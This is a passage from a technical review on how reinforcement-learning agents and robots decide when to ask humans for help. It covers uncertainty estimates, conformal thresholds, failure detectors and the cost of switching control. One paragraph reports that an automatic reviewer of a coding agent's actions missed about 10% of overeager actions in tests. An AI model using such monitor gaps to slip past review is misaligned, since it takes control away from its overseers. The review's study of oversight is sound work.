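The members of an ensemble can agree in a region where none of them has data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a curve-fitting task with training points in three tight clusters. A ten-member ensemble and a network with fixed random priors, the design HyperAgent also uses, both became confident but inaccurate in the gaps between the clusters.

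The priors fail because an untrained network of the usual kind computes an almost linear function over a short range. Training has to cancel the prior at the clusters, and a straight line that cancels another at two points cancels it everywhere between them, so the disagreement that should have remained in the gap disappears. Similarly, a robot trained extensively in two rooms could have a low u(s) in a corridor between them that it has never entered.

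Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the straight-line prior with a sum of m random waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢx + bᵢ)

They draw the frequencies ωᵢ so that the prior's values at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of about exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale the designer chooses. In the ideal case, one exact observation removes 78% of the prior variance at a distance of ℓ/2, 37% at ℓ and almost none at 3ℓ, so uncertainty rises again in the gaps between observations. The right ℓ depends on the task. After preliminary tests, they chose either 1 or 7.5 for each of their five main tasks.

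They also compared the priors on eight standard datasets, withholding the middle third of one input's range. The detection score below is the probability that a badly predicted point from the withheld range gets a higher uncertainty than a point from the familiar range. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Estimator | Detection of unfamiliar points | Correlation between uncertainty and error |
|---|---|---|
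| Ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Standard random prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Wave prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Wave prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The wave prior was best at detecting unfamiliar points, but the plain ensemble was best at ranking points by how wrong its predictions were. An agent with the wave prior would probably ask for help more reliably in unfamiliar situations, including some it could have handled alone.

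### Noise from the prior in value learning

Fixed priors cause a further problem when an agent learns values from its own later estimates. If f is the learned part of the value and g is the prior, ordinary training moves f(s) + g(s) towards r + γ(f(s′) + g(s′)), which is the same as training f alone on an altered reward:

r + γg(s′) − g(s)

If a move earns nothing, γ is 0.9 and the prior falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the altered reward is −0.95, which is almost as bad as falling into a hole. In an exact table, these alterations cancel out over an episode and do no harm. A neural network fits them only approximately, and each error enters the target for the previous state.

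DEVOTE, the algorithm of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, prevents this by splitting the estimate into separately trained parts. The first part learns values from the real rewards alone. The second learns to cancel the prior in states the agent has visited, and the amount left uncancelled is the local uncertainty. The third propagates this local uncertainty back to earlier states, similar to the uncertainty Bellman equation.

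They tested the split on a fixed policy for swinging up a pole, using averages of 16 rollouts as the true values. Ordinary training gave nearly the same uncertainty to states the policy often visited and states it rarely reached. With the split, uncertainty was low in familiar states and high elsewhere, and the value estimates were closer to the truth. On a simulated running cheetah, the uncertainty estimates improved only with length scales of 2.5 or more. With or without the split, value predictions were still poor in parts of the unfamiliar region. Nothing guarantees that DEVOTE's intervals are calibrated.

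DEVOTE also has to keep its networks able to adapt, because the uncertainty changes whenever the agent collects data, and a network trained for a long time on a changing target can stop responding to it. In a U-shaped maze, the agent eventually stopped finding new places. To counter this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues periodically move some of the weights partway towards fresh random values. An agent with an unresponsive uncertainty network might keep asking about places it had since mastered.

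These experiments concern exploration, and no agent in them asks for help. For exploration, DEVOTE also propagates back the absolute value of the remaining prior, so that positive and negative values can't cancel out. The result is no longer a variance, so a designer who used it to decide when an agent should ask for help would have to choose a new threshold.

### Larger models that disagree less

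Disagreement can also shrink because the models have grown. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves averages of several networks. These members differ less from one another than single networks do. Suppose single networks give estimates with a variance of 0.2. Averages of four such networks have a variance of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, an agent would ask for help if its ensemble used single networks and act alone if it used the averages, although it has seen the same data.

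Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network, which may average over many internal parts that would disagree if each made its own prediction. In an experiment on handwritten digits, ten-member ensembles of wider networks disagreed less, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The wider ensembles were still slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, which they had never seen in training. Disagreement still ranked the inputs usefully even though its overall level had fallen, so a relative threshold would have kept working when a fixed one failed.

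The ranking isn't always preserved. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and averaged within each group, larger groups were slightly worse at telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

The proposed fix extracts a varied set of smaller networks from one wide network. Kirsch trained ten masks, each keeping a different part of the weights while still fitting the training data. The extracted networks recovered most of the disagreement of a full ensemble. However, they were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than a simple measure of how evenly the original network spread its probability over the labels. A related method for large pre-trained vision models gave mixed results and often worsened calibration. Kirsch notes that these results do not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse. The experiments used classifiers and simple curve fitting, so the size of the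 effect on action values is unknown.

### Relative and adaptive thresholds

A designer can avoid relying on the absolute level of u(s) by comparing it with the agent's recent estimates, as Chen and colleagues do. If every estimate is four times too small, the current one still has the same rank among the last thousand. A percentile threshold therefore needs no adjustment when the designer changes the estimator, the divisor in the variance or the scale of the rewards. But it can't correct a wrong ranking, and a fixed percentile keeps the agent asking even after it has mastered the task.

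Nuttall tries to correct this by tying the percentile to the agent's progress. The method, called the Reward Adaptive Query Threshold, asks when the current uncertainty exceeds a proportion q of recent estimates. The proportion starts at 0.75. If the latest episode's return is at least the average of recent episodes, q rises by 0.05, up to 0.999. If the return is below average, q falls by the same amount, though the method stops lowering it once it reaches 0.5. (The published pseudo-code sets q back to 0.75 each time it runs, so anyone who implements the method has to store the value between calls.)

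With dropout on Cartpole, Nuttall reports that the adaptive threshold led to 33% fewer requests than the fixed one. However, the thesis's table for the adaptive method shows that this agent had used all 2,000 requests by the time it reached its final score, so the reduction presumably refers to an earlier point in training. The scores below are totals over training, with the fixed threshold first and the adaptive one second. Higher is better.

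| Task | No advice | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,166 | 1,254 / 1,313 | 1,212 / 1,238 | 1,463 / 1,385 |
| Acrobot | −15,176 | −12,857 / −11,907 | −13,959 / −14,414 | −11,154 / −11,363 |
| Mountain Car | −11,712 | −10,818 / −10,796 | −11,506 / −11,338 | −10,906 / −10,720 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,135 | 1,992 / 934 | 1,858 / 1,557 | 1,967 / 3,227 |

The adaptive threshold did about as well as the fixed one without separate tuning for each task, which is its main advantage. On Acrobot and Lunar Lander, however, every agent used up its budget before reaching its final score.

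Cartpole also suits the method unusually well. An agent that has mastered it scores exactly 200 every time, so its latest return is never below average and q climbs to its maximum. On Lunar Lander, even a skilled agent's returns vary from one landing to the next. About half of them fall below the recent average, so q would rise and fall and the agent would keep asking for help.

### Conformal prediction

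Conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples with known answers, and it comes with a guarantee that holds however badly calibrated the model is. The model must be able to give a confidence score to each possible answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect N examples with known correct answers, called the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct answer, so that a high score means the model did badly.
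3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and find the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Call it q̂.
4. In a new case, keep every answer in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

With 19 examples and ε = 0.1, the rank is 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.7, the model keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.3.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. In 18 of those places, its score is no higher than q̂ and the correct answer is kept, so the probability of keeping it is at least 90%. A worse model gives higher scores on the calibration set, which raises q̂ and makes the model keep more answers.

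*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a rule for when a robot should ask for help. Its system, KnowNo, plans the robot's next step with a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The model proposes four options, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". If conformal prediction keeps exactly one option, the robot acts alone. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

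One instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl were on the counter. If the model's confidence is 0.55 in the plastic bowl and 0.35 in the metal one, both exceed a cut-off of 0.3, so the robot asks which one to use. If the confidences were 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl would exceed the cut-off, and the robot would pick it up. The uncertainty is partly about what the person wants, so more practice with bowls would not remove it.

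Plans with several steps need a further change to the calibration, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct action, so confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 at three successive steps give a score of 0.4. A cut-off calibrated on these sequence scores has the required probability of keeping the correct action at every step.

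### What KnowNo's guarantee costs

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level, which they adjusted so that both methods had the same planning success. In the sorting task, a robot arm sorted three food items for a simulated person with strong preferences. In the kitchen task, a mobile robot handled everyday objects.

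| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target success | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans without help | 41% | 62% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Decisions on which KnowNo asked | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions on which the simpler rule asked | 72% | 81% |

KnowNo met its targets with fewer requests, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting task. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards certain option letters, planning success in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the request rate rose from 67% to 86% because maintaining the guarantee with a weaker model required more help from the person.

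Preparing the calibration set also takes human time. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for sequences. Success also depends on the person answering faithfully, the robot identifying objects correctly and its arm carrying out the chosen step, and the calibration covers none of these.

The promised success rate is an average over all cases. A robot could succeed in all of the easiest 75% of cases and only 40% of the rest, and still average 85%. The method also treats all mistakes alike. Confusing two identical cups counts as much as putting metal in a microwave, although only the second justifies interrupting someone. A designer who cares about this difference has to specify separately how harmful each mistake is.

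*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces requests for help by training the language model to account for the conformal cut-off. The training penalises the model when both the correct action and a wrong one are above the cut-off. The method was tested on a simulated grid, where a small model chose among six actions. Before training, the model was confident and wrong, so conformal prediction kept all six actions and the agent asked at every step. Ordinary training lowered the request rate to 12.7%, and the new method lowered it to 9.7%. Both trained models succeeded in 98.7% of missions, against a target of 95%.

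The target itself had a larger effect. When it was raised from 85% to 96%, the same trained model went from asking on 1.0% of steps to asking on 13.3%, and the share of missions it finished without help fell from 92% to 38%.

### When the calibration data no longer match

The rank argument requires the calibration examples and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that a guarantee calibrated on one distribution holds only on that distribution. KnowNo comes close to exchangeability because its language model stays fixed and its designers draw test cases from the same source as the calibration set.

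While an agent is still learning, its calibration examples go out of date, because each update changes its value estimates and the states it visits. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) addresses this problem for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. It sets aside part of the data, measures the temporal-difference errors on that part, and divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high quantile of those errors. A disagreement of 0.5 becomes 2 if the quantile is 0.25, but 0.1 if the quantile is 5.

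This gives different tasks a common scale, which Nuttall's thresholds of 0.05 to 16 lacked. It provides no guarantee for individual states, as Upadhyay acknowledges, and the coverage holds only at the moment of calibration, so UNIQ recomputes the quantile during training. The quantile took about 300,000 steps to settle, and until then an agent that used it to decide when to ask would have an unreliable threshold. Temporal-difference errors also include randomness in the task, so the quantile is larger in a noisy task. The agent would therefore ask less often there, even if it had learned no more about the task. Upadhyay used the scale to make value estimates more cautious and did not test it on requests for help.

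A conformal threshold can still work after the situation changes, but it isn't guaranteed to. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner on grids with keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The planner succeeded in 98.1% of the missions and asked for help on 6% of steps. The change was mild, though, because the new missions involved the same four kinds of task.

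## Under-asking in unfamiliar situations

Under-asking becomes dangerous when a new situation makes the agent's policy wrong without lowering its confidence.

### How an agent can be confident and wrong

Suppose a robot trains on many grids, and the goal is always somewhere in the rightmost column. Both "move towards the goal" and "move right" explain all the rewards it receives. On a grid with the goal on the left, a robot that has learned to move right will walk away from it, and its value estimates will be as high as they were in training.

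An ensemble can detect this problem only if its members have learned different rules. If four heads value a move to the right at 0.9 and the fifth values it at 0, the variance for that action is 0.13 (dividing by five), which exceeds a threshold of 0.1. But all five heads trained on the same grids and have the same gap in their data. If "move right" is the easier rule to learn, they may all learn it, and the variance is then close to zero. Adding heads or more grids of the same kind doesn't help. Smaller networks wouldn't help either, although they can restore disagreement that has collapsed in wide ones.

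The agent may also lack the information it would need to be uncertain. A neural network converts each image into a set of internal features, φ(s), and training favours features that help the agent earn reward. If the goal never moves, a feature that tracks its position earns nothing extra, and the network may never develop one. An uncertainty estimate that depends only on these features has the form

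u(s) = g(φ(s))

Two states with the same features then have the same uncertainty, whatever formula g the designer chooses.

### The coin that moved

Trinh and colleagues tested such a case in CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for any other outcome. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and kept heading right.

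The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action. The supervisor was another PPO agent trained on levels with the moved coin. Each request for help covered one step, and the agent did not learn from the answers. Trinh and colleagues compared seven triggers for asking on 1,000 test levels. Five use the agent's action probabilities or its *logits*, the raw scores behind those probabilities. The other two use Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training examples into as small a sphere as possible and scores new examples by their distance from its centre.

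| Trigger | The agent asks when |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Its most probable action has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | Its highest logit is low |
| Sampled probability | The action it is about to take has a low probability |
| Sampled logit | The action it is about to take has a low logit |
| Entropy | Its probabilities are spread widely over the actions |
| Deep SVDD, raw | The image is unlike those seen in training |
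| Deep SVDD, latent | The agent's internal features are unlike those in training |

Each threshold was a percentile of the agent's scores on training levels, so it fixed the request rate in familiar levels. On levels where the coin had been moved, the action-based triggers still produced almost the same request rates, so the agent's confidence had hardly dropped overall, even though its policy was now wrong about where to go.

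Trinh and colleagues set no penalty for requests and compared the triggers at equal request rates. Asking always beat not asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and the five action-based triggers did about equally well. But these five mostly made the agent ask at the far wall, where the coin had been in training, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at the wall still raised its score, presumably because the supervisor could sometimes lead it back, but would have been useless if passing the coin had been irreversible.

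The raw-image detector was barely better than the action-based triggers. A coin takes up few pixels, and the levels already vary in backgrounds, ground colours and monsters, so a moved coin may add little to the anomaly score. The detector using the agent's features did better and asked throughout the level, but its requests showed no connection with the coin's appearance.

An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly outscored all the action-based triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detectors, probably because some of its requests came before it reached the coin. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps makes two requests on average in the twenty steps before the coin, while one that asks only at the far wall makes none in that stretch. Much of the improvement over acting alone therefore came from the supervisor's skill, which helped even when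 the requests were badly timed.

### What two reference policies revealed

Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies directly on the test levels to see how much better the timing of help requests could be. At each step, these policies chose only between the agent's action and the supervisor's. One received the raw image, and the other the agent's internal features. Neither would be practical, since designers rarely have access to the situations an agent will meet in use.

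| Information available to the reference policy | Request rate with the coin present | Request rate with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies scored far higher than any trigger, and higher than the supervisor playing alone. The supervisor was an imperfect program, so choosing between it and the agent could produce a higher score than either achieved alone.

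The image-based policy consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The feature-based policy tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there could help even without information about the coin.

Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked so well that the policy may not have learned to use weak information about the coin. Training a separate program to locate the coin from the features would be a more direct test. Trinh and colleagues also conclude that a method for asking for help must suit the agent's training algorithm, although they tested only PPO and one game.

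The coin was visible in the raw image, but the image doesn't show that a moved coin matters and a new background doesn't. The image-based policy learned this from rewards in the test levels, and none of the triggers could use those rewards.

### Nineteen environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested similar triggers more widely. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), pairs an agent that has mastered one set of tasks with a supervisor that has mastered a changed set. A coordination policy selects which of them acts at each step. Designers must develop this policy without access to the supervisor or the changed tasks.

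The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The changes include larger grids, harder game levels, and objects with new shapes and colours. All the supervisors are programs. Each step under the supervisor's control carries a penalty, so the reward becomes

r = R(s, a) − αR̄

where R̄ is the supervisor's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. If the supervisor earns 10 in a 50-step game, R̄ is 0.2, and with α = 0.5 each step under its control costs 0.1. At α = 1, handing over the whole task earns about zero. The final score combines the results for six values of α.

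Danesh and colleagues choose a threshold without using the changed tasks by simulating the test on the training tasks. A weaker version of the agent, given less training, acts as the agent, and the fully trained agent acts as the supervisor. They then use the threshold that works best in the simulation for the actual test. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will perform on the changed tasks. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable weaker version, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

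They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method scored highest in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. The table shows where triggers came close to a reference policy trained on the changed tasks and where they did not.

| Environment | Change from training to test | Triggers close to the reference policy |
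|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (grid) | 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 squares | Maximum logit |
| LavaGap (grid) | Larger grid with a lava barrier | Margin between the two most probable actions; Deep SVDD with the agent's features and action probabilities |
| Climber (video game) | Easy to hard levels | Action-based triggers |
| Five robot-arm tasks | New object shapes and colours | None |

In one robot-arm task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest reference policy scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best trigger. The gaps in the other four tasks were larger, at 21–40%.

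The three successes are consistent with the explanation given for the moved coin. Keys, doors and lava determined the reward in both versions of the grids, so representing them helped the agent earn reward. Climber's harder levels likewise required more of the same climbing. Danesh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their reference policies provide some support for it. Adding the raw observation to the agent's own features or action scores improved these policies in 15 of the 19 environments. The improvement was smaller in the grids, where the agent's features already contain most of the relevant information.

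Action-based triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments but did worse in the moved-coin experiment. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple triggers are often enough when a change affects mainly the agent's behaviour rather than the look of the environment. However, they ran Deep SVDD with its default settings. In their appendix, the agent also asks for help when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, the opposite of the rule in the main text. If the experiments followed the appendix, the agent asked in the most familiar states, and the comparison is of little use for judging anomaly detection.

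Choosing the threshold on the actual changed tasks barely improved the results, except in two games, so the choice of threshold was not the main difficulty. Replacing the threshold rule with a policy trained on those tasks improved results substantially in 10 environments. A single confidence score with one cut-off is apparently too simple a rule for many of these tasks.

### Warnings that come too late

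An accurate warning is useless if it comes after the decisive action. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of danger in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They first trained agents on small grids with one goal and one lava square, then tested them on new grids of the same kind. Even after training on 1,000 grids, an ordinary Q-learning agent sometimes walked into the lava.

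Two changes significantly reduced these deaths: averaging the values of nine networks, and adding a *blocker*, a classifier that blocks moves it predicts will be fatal. In one grid, a single network rated the lava square highest, but the average of all nine did not. Averaging helped here because the networks made different mistakes. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent solved fewer new grids when it used the blocker, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe moves.

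The second danger was lava in a simplified version of CoinRun, where the coin stayed on the right. A bad jump puts the agent in the air for a few steps before it lands in the lava. No later action can prevent the fall, so a blocker that vetoes only the last move before the harm is too late. Combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce the number of falls either.

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the five agents' value estimates could at least predict a fall. They computed

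U = αμ + βσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates for the current state, and α and β are weights. (A low expected return is itself a warning sign, so α would normally be negative.) When U exceeds a threshold, the agent requests an intervention. In the experiment nobody intervened, and the researchers only checked whether U predicted falls in 1,000 new levels.

For agents trained on 10 levels, predictions of a fall one step ahead were more accurate when they included σ. Including σ helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, which were much less accurate overall, or when the agents had trained on more levels. The trigger therefore worked best when the agent was already in mid-air and the supervisor could do nothing, whereas a useful request would have to come before the jump.

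Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measure warnings against a *point of no return*, the moment after which the robot's estimated chance of success never rises above 10%. They studied OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, it made 500 attempts at ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and succeeded in 51.6% of them. To estimate the chance of success at different moments, the researchers restored saved moments from the attempts and let the robot continue from each several times.

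A simple classifier predicted failure from the model's internal activations, averaged over 40 steps. It raised an alarm when the predicted probability of failure reached a threshold at two checks in a row.

| Threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median notice, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
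| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

These rates would be harder to accept in a more reliable robot. If it failed in only 5 of 100 attempts, the lowest threshold would produce about 61 false alarms and warn of about four failures in time.

A detector can look better than it is when its evaluation includes steps after the point of no return. Over all steps, the classifier scored a failing attempt higher than a successful one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Over only the steps before the point of no return, it did so 71% of the time. Successful attempts end early, so most late steps come from failures and are easy to classify.

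The point of no return also depends on who acts next. Rogers and colleagues let the robot's own policy continue, so they measured what the robot could still recover from. A person might rescue an attempt the robot could not, in which case some alarms counted as late would still be useful.

### Failure detectors for robots

A robot can handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail in a familiar one because an object slips or small control errors add up. *EqC* (2026) therefore argues that a person should take over when the robot is failing at its task, whether or not its surroundings look new. This avoids the over-asking caused by novelty detectors and theoretical rules based on distance from known states, but a robot that waits for signs of failure may ask too late.

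Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. It checks for erratic changes in the robot's planned actions and uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to assess whether the robot is making progress. *ARMADA* (2025) reports a detector over 20% more accurate than Sentinel's test for erratic actions, and uses it to call in a human. This detector relies entirely on the policy's internal features, so it could miss a danger those features don't represent.

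Other systems are designed to warn earlier. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the part of each attempt just before the failure. At the same false-alarm rate, this increased early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts failure after the robot has taken 60 actions in an altered scene. It caught 71% of the attempts that eventually failed and raised false alarms in 12.5% of the successful ones. In one failure it missed, the robot moved normally at first, then barely moved between about steps 68 and 180. A later check might have caught this failure, but it would have left less time to help.

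The most accurate detector doesn't always give the earliest warning. Farooq and Arrieta (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, compared three models on data from three robot navigation studies. Qwen was the best overall at classifying situations as safe or unsafe, but InternVL gave better early warning in several configurations. Choosing a detector by accuracy alone could therefore make an agent ask for help later.

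A detector's threshold may also stop working in a new environment. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) sets thresholds using only successful runs. In simulation, thresholds from familiar conditions still worked after the camera shifted. On physical robots, thresholds fitted to the new conditions helped, but fitting them requires successful runs in each new environment, which an agent that has just entered an unfamiliar situation doesn't have.

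Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, look for a warning signal that carries over from one visual change to another. OpenVLA's activations contain signs of imminent failure when the images change. They label the period just before each failure and measure how often a detector raises an alarm once its threshold is set, because a detector can interrupt people too often even if its signal separates failures well on average.

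### Planning for the worst plausible model

An agent can also become cautious without comparing its uncertainty to a threshold. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, train an ensemble of networks to predict rewards and then plan against the most pessimistic predictions. Suppose an agent that has learned to label handwritten digits sees a picture of a shoe, and four reward models give these predictions:

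| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label it "7" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ask for help | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent that maximises the mean labels the shoe "7", while one that plans for the worst model asks for help. The full method repeatedly draws N models, finds the k models under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under their average. The most cautious version tested used the single worst of 20 models.

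In the main experiment, agents trained on 60,000 images of digits. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned 0, and an eleventh action always earned 0.25. The researchers called this action "ask for help", but no supervisor answered and the agent had no information about what it meant. In the first version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain that the models agree on the reward for this action because training favours small weights, which leads each network to predict 0.25 for every image.

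The agents then saw pictures of clothing and letters. The table shows how often the most cautious version asked for help.

| How the agent planned | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole set of images | 29% | 6% |
| A separate plan for each image | 89% | 68% |

Planning separately for each image makes a large difference because the agent can consider the worst models for that image. Models that are worst on average over thousands of images may still predict a high reward for a wrong label on a particular one. Without worst-case planning, agents asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. The cautious agents also asked on less than 2% of familiar digits, so they rarely over-asked there. When they labelled a letter instead of asking, the letter usually resembled a digit, as "o" and "s" do.

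When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the models on only 1% of the digits, planning for the worst did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the models had not yet learned that the help action gave a steady reward. The effect returned when they trained the models on 10% of the digits. In another version of the experiment, an extra input showed whether help was available. When help was unavailable, the cautious agents never chose the help action and instead picked labels that would lose less if wrong.

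Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested agents in a driving simulation where the training data had included obstacles only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the agents that planned for the average reward almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents slowed down because hitting an obstacle beside the road had carried a penalty in training, and some of the reward models predicted that penalty on the road too. If obstacles had never affected the reward, nothing in the training data would have led the models to predict a penalty, and even those predicting the lowest rewards might have favoured driving fast.

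The designer still has to set the agent's level of caution, using k and N instead of a threshold. The experiments needed 2,000 reward networks, and the method assumes that the agent already knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about rewards. The help action must also have given a steady reward throughout training. An agent that can first ask a supervisor for help only after deployment, as in YRC-Bench, would not have this experience to use in planning.

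## Over-asking and the limits of human attention

A lower threshold reduces under-asking, but when serious mistakes are rare, most of the resulting requests are needless even if the trigger is accurate.

### Rare mistakes and many requests

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and needs help on 10 of them. Its trigger catches 95% of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,990. On average the agent makes 9.5 needed requests and 499.5 needless ones, so under 2% of its 509 requests are needed. At ten seconds per answer, a person would spend about 85 minutes answering all of them.

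False alarms dominate because so many more steps can produce them. For half of the requests to be needed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If the trigger stays the same, the needed share also shrinks as the agent gets better at its task:

| Steps that need help, out of 10,000 | Requests | Share of requests that are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% |
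| 10 | 509 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 501 | 0.2% |

An agent that improves from 100 such steps to 10 needs help a tenth as often, yet it makes only 14% fewer requests.

Similar proportions appear in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, a program that writes and runs code. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex needs no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. If the reviewer was right every time, only about 1% of those interruptions would have been needed. However, in tests with invented cases of an overeager agent, the reviewer missed about 10% of the actions it should have stopped.

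### Where needless requests come from

An agent sometimes asks for help needlessly because it mistakes noise for ignorance, as the robot beside the hole does when the supervisor can only name a direction.

Harmless novelty is another source of over-asking. A kitchen robot may never have seen a striped tablecloth, but the pattern doesn't change how it should pick up a cup. A novelty detector measures how unusual the scene is but not how harmful a mistake would be.

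A third source is an estimate that hovers around the threshold. Suppose u(s) takes these values on eight successive steps:

0.08, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11, 0.07, 0.04

With a threshold of 0.1, the robot calls the supervisor three times for one step each. Each call requires two changes of control, one at the start and one at the end. The supervisor performs only three actions, but before each one has to stop other work, look at the scene and figure out what is happening.

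### What switching costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include these interruptions in their measure of the supervisor's burden:

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of supervisor actions)

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If a person takes control ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20. If the person takes control twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. L could be much larger than 1 for someone who has to walk over to the robot, and most of the burden would then come from switching.

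LazyDAgger is a method for imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a supervisor. It builds on SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. SafeDAgger uses this prediction both to start and to end the supervisor's interventions, so one wrong prediction can cut an intervention short.

LazyDAgger calls the supervisor in the same way but changes how control returns to the robot. While the supervisor is acting, the robot can compare its own proposed action with the supervisor's, so it no longer needs the classifier. It takes back control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

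The same idea works for u(s). If the robot in the example asks for help when u(s) is above 0.1 but takes control back only when it is below 0.05, it makes one call lasting six steps, assuming that the same states follow whoever is in control. The burden changes from 6L + 3 to 2L + 6, which is lower whenever L is above 0.75. With L = 5, it drops from 33 to 16.

Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program as the supervisor. On average, it switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger. It also switched less often in a simulated cloth-smoothing task but required more supervisor actions, so whether it saved time there depends on L. With a physical robot handling fabric, it switched 60% less often and had a 60% higher success rate.

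### ThriftyDAgger

Hysteresis makes requests fewer and longer, but the robot still needs a good reason to make the first one. In a follow-up, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that neither novelty nor expected disagreement with the supervisor is enough. Placing a ring over a cylinder may be familiar and still leave little room for error. When the arm moves through empty space, on the other hand, the robot and the person can choose quite different actions without any harm. ThriftyDAgger therefore tests for novelty and risk separately:

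1. Train a bootstrapped ensemble of five policies on the supervisor's demonstrations. The *novelty* of a state is the variance among the actions they propose.
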